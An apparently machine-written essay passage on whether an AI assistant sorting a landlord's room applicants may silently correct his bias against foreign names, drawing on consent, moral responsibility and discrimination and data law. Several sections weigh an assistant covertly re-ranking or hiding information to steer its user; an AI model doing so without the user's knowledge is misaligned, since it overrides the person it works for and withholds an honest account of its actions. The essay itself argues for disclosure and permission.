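A standing instruction gives the assistant the clearest authority to adjust a person's choices. For example, a person might ask it to even out any gap in how they treat applicants with local and foreign names. The instruction can include permission not to mention every change, just as someone who turns on automatic spelling correction doesn't expect a notice for each word. But an instruction given with names in mind doesn't obviously cover a tendency to skip applicants with children. The assistant should ask before extending the instruction, and remind the person from time to time that it is still in force.

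One-off permission covers less than a standing instruction, but it is better informed because the person can look at the figures and the proposed list before agreeing. It is a good way to begin, since someone who has approved the same change for three lettings knows what a standing instruction would commit them to.

An announced default relies on the user's silence, which may mean agreement, inattention or a belief that the software knows best. Fath, Larrick and Soll's checklist experiments showed how much the design of a form affects what people choose to see. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their disclosure might lose its effect as people get used to it, and the same could happen to a notice at the top of every list. An opt-out is therefore better suited to changes that most people would accept and that attribute nothing to the user, such as hiding names until he has read the message.

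An assistant that silently corrects a person's bias can appeal only to hypothetical consent, the claim that the person would agree if asked. A doctor may have to rely on such a claim when a patient is unconscious, but the assistant can ask the person.

How much consent the assistant needs depends on what the change assumes about the person. It doesn't need special permission to ignore names when it ranks messages, because that only removes an input the person never asked it to use, though it should explain its ranking if they want to know. Moving messages up to offset the person's expected behaviour assumes that they have a bias they would reject, so the assistant should have their permission or a standing instruction to do this.

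It is unclear how many people would give such permission. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) that most research on AI persuasion measures changes in attitudes among people who had to take part, and does not examine whether people consider the practice legitimate. Fulay and colleagues leave to future research the question of whether people would endorse an AI trustee once they understood the trade-offs.

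A survey that asked whether AI should correct "people's biases" would probably exaggerate support, because respondents may be thinking of other people, and participants in the checklist experiments were stricter with others than with themselves. Asking landlords about their own inboxes, both before and after they see their reply rates, would be more informative.

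## What is owed to the people the choice affects

When a student avoids physics because she associates it with men, the bias mostly harms her. But the man letting the room has 200 applicants, so he loses almost nothing by skipping those with foreign names. His bias harms the applicants he skips, and other landlords may be treating them the same way.

A bias is self-regarding if it mainly harms the person who holds it, and other-regarding if it mainly harms other people. Many biases are mixed. For example, a manager who underrates women harms both the female candidates and her employer. Being harmed by a bias doesn't always give someone a claim against the person who holds it. A woman who rarely answers men of one ethnicity on a dating app disappoints some of them, but she doesn't owe any of them a date. Applicants whom a landlord overlooks because of their origin have a stronger claim, because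 people need somewhere to live, he has publicly offered a room, and many countries forbid landlords to reject people on that basis. Each applicant is owed the same consideration as the others, even though they can't all have the room.

### Whether the applicants' claim needs his consent

If the student thinks it over and still prefers history, she wrongs nobody, and an assistant that keeps pushing physics is overruling her. All five premises matter in her case. In the landlord's case, the argument can start from the applicants instead. They should not lose their chance of a reply because of their names, so an assistant should not take that chance away. This argument holds whether or not the landlord has noticed his bias or would reject it. It even applies to a landlord who defends the pattern, and he is less likely to change without outside pressure.

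The other premises change too. The assistant only has to show that its own ranking puts every foreign name below every local one, not that the landlord is biased. An improvement now means a fairer chance for the applicants, whether or not the landlord is happier with his tenant. And the assistant doesn't need his consent to refuse to produce that ranking, just as a locksmith doesn't need a customer's consent to refuse to open a neighbour's door.

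But the locksmith's right to refuse doesn't entitle him to change the customer's own locks. Similarly, the applicants' claim gives the assistant a reason to keep names out of its own ranking, but doesn't permit it to offset what the man does when he reads the messages.

A defender of silent re-ranking could object that this distinction matters more to the assistant than to the applicants, who want replies. The objection would be hard to answer if the bias were certain and the assistant could not help openly. But his past replies are weak evidence of a bias, and the assistant can talk to him. Re-ranking also moves some local applicants down, and they have the same claim to equal consideration.

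Another worry is that almost every choice affects someone. A landlord who turns away smokers or dog owners disadvantages them, and a provider that needed no consent to protect third parties could end up rewriting most of his preferences. One reasonable limit is to correct a bias without consent only when a legislature has already prohibited that basis for that kind of decision. The provider then doesn't have to decide for a million landlords which preferences are acceptable, but its corrections will have the same gaps as the law, and those differ from country to country.

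An endorsed bias wrongs applicants just as much, but it calls for a different remedy. Suppose a landlord says he would rather not live with people who have foreign names. Moving these applicants up his list would only send them to viewings with a man who has already decided against them. The assistant would serve them better by refusing to sort by name and telling him so.

### Responsibility for a bias one has not noticed

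The applicants may have a claim even if the man is not to blame, and philosophers disagree about whether he is. Jennifer Saul argued in 2013 that we should not blame people for a bias they are completely unaware of and have absorbed from a prejudiced culture. She added that we may blame them if they learn they are probably biased and do nothing about it.

Neil Levy reaches a similar conclusion from theories that tie responsibility to control. In The Brains Blog's *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, he defines "personal-level control" as deliberate and deliberative. The man has this control over whether he answers a message, but not over the unfairness of his answer, because he doesn't know it is unfair. Levy recommends applying such theories mechanically and accepting the results, however counterintuitive. Someone who finds the man obviously at fault may take this result as a reason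 to doubt the theory.

Jules Holroyd is less willing to excuse people, and in *Responsibility for implicit bias* (Holroyd, 2012) rejects the claim that blaming them for their biases is counterproductive. The paper argues that seeing ourselves as sometimes open to blame for bias could be constructive. It also describes a more lenient view, that people are responsible only for how they respond to learning that they are probably biased, for instance if they fail to take precautions. *Implicit bias, awareness and imperfect cognitions* (Holroyd, 2015) distinguishes several senses of awareness and argues that responsibility requires only one of them. On this account, whether people are to blame for their ignorance may depend on how implicit biases relate to other imperfections in our thinking.

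Michael Brownstein holds that an action can reflect on someone if it expresses what they care about, even if they don't know they care about it or wouldn't endorse caring about it. If the man relaxes whenever he sees a familiar name, familiarity may matter to him more than he admits. In that case, sincerely saying that names don't matter would not excuse him. But he may skip some names only because they are hard to read, which probably doesn't express anything he cares about.

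These philosophers disagree mainly about people who don't know they are biased. Once the assistant reports the two reply rates, the man has the awareness that Levy's kind of control requires, and he can no longer use Saul's excuse if he ignores the report. If the assistant silently corrects his list, he remains ignorant and perhaps blameless, while the provider's software has the evidence. The provider also chose to rank messages by predicted reply and can check how this affects people with foreign names far more easily than he can, so its excuse is weaker than his. A landlord who half suspects he is biased and hands over the sorting to avoid finding out also has a weak excuse, because he chose to stay ignorant.

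Robin Zheng's summary, on the same blog page as Rees's *A Virtue Ethics Response to Implicit Bias*, recommends setting aside whether a biased action reflects badly on the person and asking instead about accountability, meaning what we may demand of people, including that they put something right. A driver who has unknowingly blocked a neighbour's gate has to move the car whether or not he was careless. This seems the better approach for the applicants, who shouldn't have to wait for a theory of blame before they get a fair reading.

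### Discrimination without intent

Britain's *Equality Act 2010* bans direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race, which includes ethnic and national origins. The person discriminating need not be aware of it. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held under an earlier law that people can discriminate directly without realising that race influenced them.

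Under section 19 of the Act, which Legal Action Group's *Introduction and statutory machinery* reproduces, a rule that applies to everyone is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Whoever applies the rule can defend it as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 also distinguishes indirect from direct discrimination, and it covers housing available to the public. Germany implemented the directive in its equal treatment act, which the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026) would amend.

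An assistant that ranks people lower because of foreign-sounding names looks like direct discrimination. Suppose it ignores names but has learned that the man prefers long messages. People writing in a second language may write shorter ones, so the ranking could discriminate indirectly. He could defend preferring applicants who share a language with him, since they will be sharing a kitchen, but ranking them by message length would be harder to defend.

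The American counterpart of indirect discrimination is disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act bans discrimination based on race, national origin and five other characteristics. As the Federal Register (2026) recounts, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out in 2013 how to judge a practice that has a discriminatory effect. The complainant must first show the effect. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate interest. If the defendant succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest. Ranking by predicted reply could fail this last step, because the assistant could save the man just as much time without using names.

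The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. The California Civil Rights Department (2026), citing that decision, argues that such claims help to counteract unconscious prejudice, since nobody has to prove what a landlord was thinking. But the claims apply to policies, and a landlord's habit of skimming past certain names hardly counts as one. A program that ranks every applicant by predicted reply is much closer to a policy, so an assistant that automates the habit may open it to a disparate impact claim.

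Federal agencies have been abandoning the disparate impact doctrine since President Trump ordered them to in April 2025. In September 2025 HUD announced it would prioritise intentional discrimination, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In January 2026 HUD proposed deleting its disparate impact rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule in April 2026 that ended its use of the doctrine for lending, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports, and the Education Department dropped it for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

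These changes don't repeal the Fair Housing Act or overturn the 2015 decision. *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explains that if HUD's proposal takes effect, courts will decide without guidance from agency rules when such claims can succeed. States also have their own laws. Several have sued HUD over its new guidance, which they say threatens the department's practice of referring complaints to states with broader protections, according to American Banker's *Democratic AGs sue HUD over fair housing guidance*. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, according to a National Fair Housing Alliance statement welcoming the move (NFHA, 2026). A provider that followed only the federal agencies could therefore still break the law in many states.

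### People who share their own home

The man lives in the flat, and legislators often give people more freedom to choose whom they live with. Under Schedule 5 of the *Equality Act 2010*, most of the rules on letting don't apply to someone who lives in small premises and shares facilities such as a kitchen with people from outside his household. Premises count as small if they normally have room for no more than six people besides that household. The ban on race discrimination still applies, so he could turn someone down for her religion but not for her ethnic or national origin. The same is true of owner-occupiers who let or sell privately, without an agent or advertisement.

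German law has long had a broader exemption for rentals that create a close personal relationship, such as when landlord and tenant will live on the same property. In the United States, the Fair Housing Act, as published on govinfo, exempts rooms in buildings for up to four families if the owner lives there. State laws can be stricter. Pennsylvania exempts such a building only if it has no more than two units, according to the Housing Equality Center of Pennsylvania's *Exemptions to the Fair Housing Act*.

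An exemption for the landlord may not protect whoever helps him. The Pro Bono Desk Manual's *Exempted Dwellings*, a guide for volunteer lawyers, warns that an exempt owner's broker is not exempt, and that the owner may still be liable for race discrimination under older civil rights statutes. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice ruled on 29 January 2026 that an estate agent may not reject applicants because their names sound foreign, as The African Courier's *Housing Discrimination Unlawful, Germany's Top Court Rules* reports. The agent had to pay 3,000 euros. According to Kirschner (2026), the court also allowed the applicant to prove her case by applying again under a false name. Applicants could test an AI assistant the same way, and more easily, because it will sort any number of messages.

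It is uncertain whether courts would treat software like an estate agent. An American appeals court decided in 2012 that the Fair Housing Act does not cover the choice of a roommate, and that a website could therefore match people by sex and family status. On that reasoning, an assistant may help with any choice the user may lawfully make. The man's freedom to choose whom he lives with is a good reason not to force a flatmate on him, but a weaker reason for a company to build the sorting tool, since the company won't be living with the flatmate.

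### When the adjustment itself discriminates

Bans on direct discrimination also protect people with local names. Suppose the assistant shows the man 8 local and 12 foreign applicants instead of 10 of each. Two local applicants lose their places on the list because of their names. If the earlier gap in his replies was due to timing, there was no discrimination against foreign applicants to offset the discrimination against these two.

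British law may sometimes allow such measures. The *Equality Act 2010* permits "positive action", meaning proportionate steps to help people overcome a disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic. A provider relying on this would need a reasonable belief that the disadvantage exists, perhaps based on evidence about the housing market. It would also have to explain why it moved people up and down by origin instead of hiding everyone's name, which may be difficult.

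In American law, much can depend on explicit permission. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act otherwise forbids lenders to consider race, but it allows them to create "special purpose credit programs" for groups with particular needs. In August 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance condemned a federal rollback of these programs. No comparable provision explicitly permits a company to re-sort one landlord's inbox.

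A provider's duty to avoid unequal effects may seem to conflict with a ban on treating people unequally. The provider can often respect both by removing whatever causes the unequal effect, such as the name or the word count, without giving anyone a bonus for belonging to a group.

### What an assistant may infer about its user

To correct a particular man's bias, an assistant has to build a profile of his prejudices. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their preferences or behaviour. An estimate of how much less often the man replies to people with foreign names fits this definition. The GDPR allows profiling, but a provider needs a legal basis for it and must tell people what it does with their data. The man can also ask to see his data. Even an accurate prejudice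 score is hard to reconcile with these rules if it is kept secret.

The GDPR lets companies process sensitive data, including racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs and political opinions, only under listed exceptions such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive even if it reveals such facts only indirectly. Labelling each applicant "foreign" on the basis of a name therefore probably counts as processing sensitive data, and the man can't consent for them. A record of how he reacts to foreigners might reveal his political opinions, though this is less clear. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activities may cover him, but it doesn't cover the company that supplies the assistant.

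The GDPR also protects the applicants by restricting decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If the man never reads past the 20th message, the ranking has in practice excluded everyone placed lower. Losing one room may matter less than being refused credit, but an assistant that sorts applicants for thousands of landlords could keep the same person out of many rooms.

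The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Silent re-ranking could meet the first part of this test, since the man doesn't know why he is reading certain messages first. It usually wouldn't meet the harm condition, because he ends up with a suitable tenant. So the ban probably doesn't cover silent correction, although a provider that used the same technique to steer him towards tenants who paid it a fee would be at greater risk of breaching it.

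The Act has a separate rule on using sensitive data to detect bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this rule used to cover only providers of high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include sorting applicants for a private room. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July, extended the rule to other AI systems. Their providers may now process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The new article mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. This includes the man's assistant if it keeps learning from his replies to lists it sorted.

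The conditions are demanding. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. A provider can usually use invented messages that differ only in the name to test whether its ranking penalises foreign names, so it would struggle to justify labelling real applicants. The deletion rule also makes it hard to keep a permanent file on whom the man favours. The article does not oblige providers to look for bias.

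Critics think even this goes too far. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) objected that the proposal made sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers, and called this especially dangerous for groups who already face discrimination. According to Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities supported the aim but warned against weakening people's rights. Their concerns apply to the landlord's inbox, where a list of which applicants are probably foreign would help an assistant protect them but would be just as useful to a landlord who wanted to exclude them.

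### Refusing, hiding names and re-ranking

Suppose 100 of the 200 applicants have foreign names and the messages are otherwise alike. The man reads only 20 messages. If names affect him, he answers half of the messages he reads from applicants with local names and a third of those from applicants with foreign names, but half of both when he can't see the names. If names don't affect him, because the old gap in replies was due to timing, he answers half of all the messages he reads. The table shows how many replies each group can expect.

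| What the assistant does | Names affect him | Names do not affect him |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks by predicted reply, using names | 10 local, 0 foreign | 10 local, 0 foreign |
| Refuses to sort, so he reads 20 at random | 5 local, 3.3 foreign | 5 local, 5 foreign |
| Ranks without names but shows them | 5 local, 3.3 foreign | 5 local, 5 foreign |
| Hides names until he has replied | 5 local, 5 foreign | 5 local, 5 foreign |
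| Shows him 8 local and 12 foreign applicants | 4 local, 4 foreign | 4 local, 6 foreign |

Most of the harm in the table comes from ranking by predicted reply, and the assistant can avoid ranking that way without asking anyone. Refusing the whole task helps the applicants no more than ranking without names, and it may help them less, because the man still has 200 messages to get through and might turn to another assistant that uses the names. A narrower refusal makes more sense. If he asks the assistant to put foreign names at the bottom, it can tell him it won't and offer to sort by moving date instead.

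Hiding the names gives both groups the same number of replies whether or not he is biased. If he is biased, it also produces two more replies than re-ranking, since he no longer passes over good messages because of the name. But the assistant is withholding part of the messages people sent him, so it should tell him and let him see the originals. If he looks straight away, or loses interest once he learns the names, the applicants are no worse off than if the assistant had ranked the messages without using the names but left them visible, apart from any time they spend on an unsuccessful viewing.

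Re-ranking can still help when a message reveals the applicant's origin even with the name hidden. But the assistant has to estimate the man's bias, sort people by origin and move some of them down, so it faces every legal difficulty that hiding names avoids. Re-ranking is easiest to defend when he has asked for it, the evidence of his bias is strong, and hiding the names has already failed.
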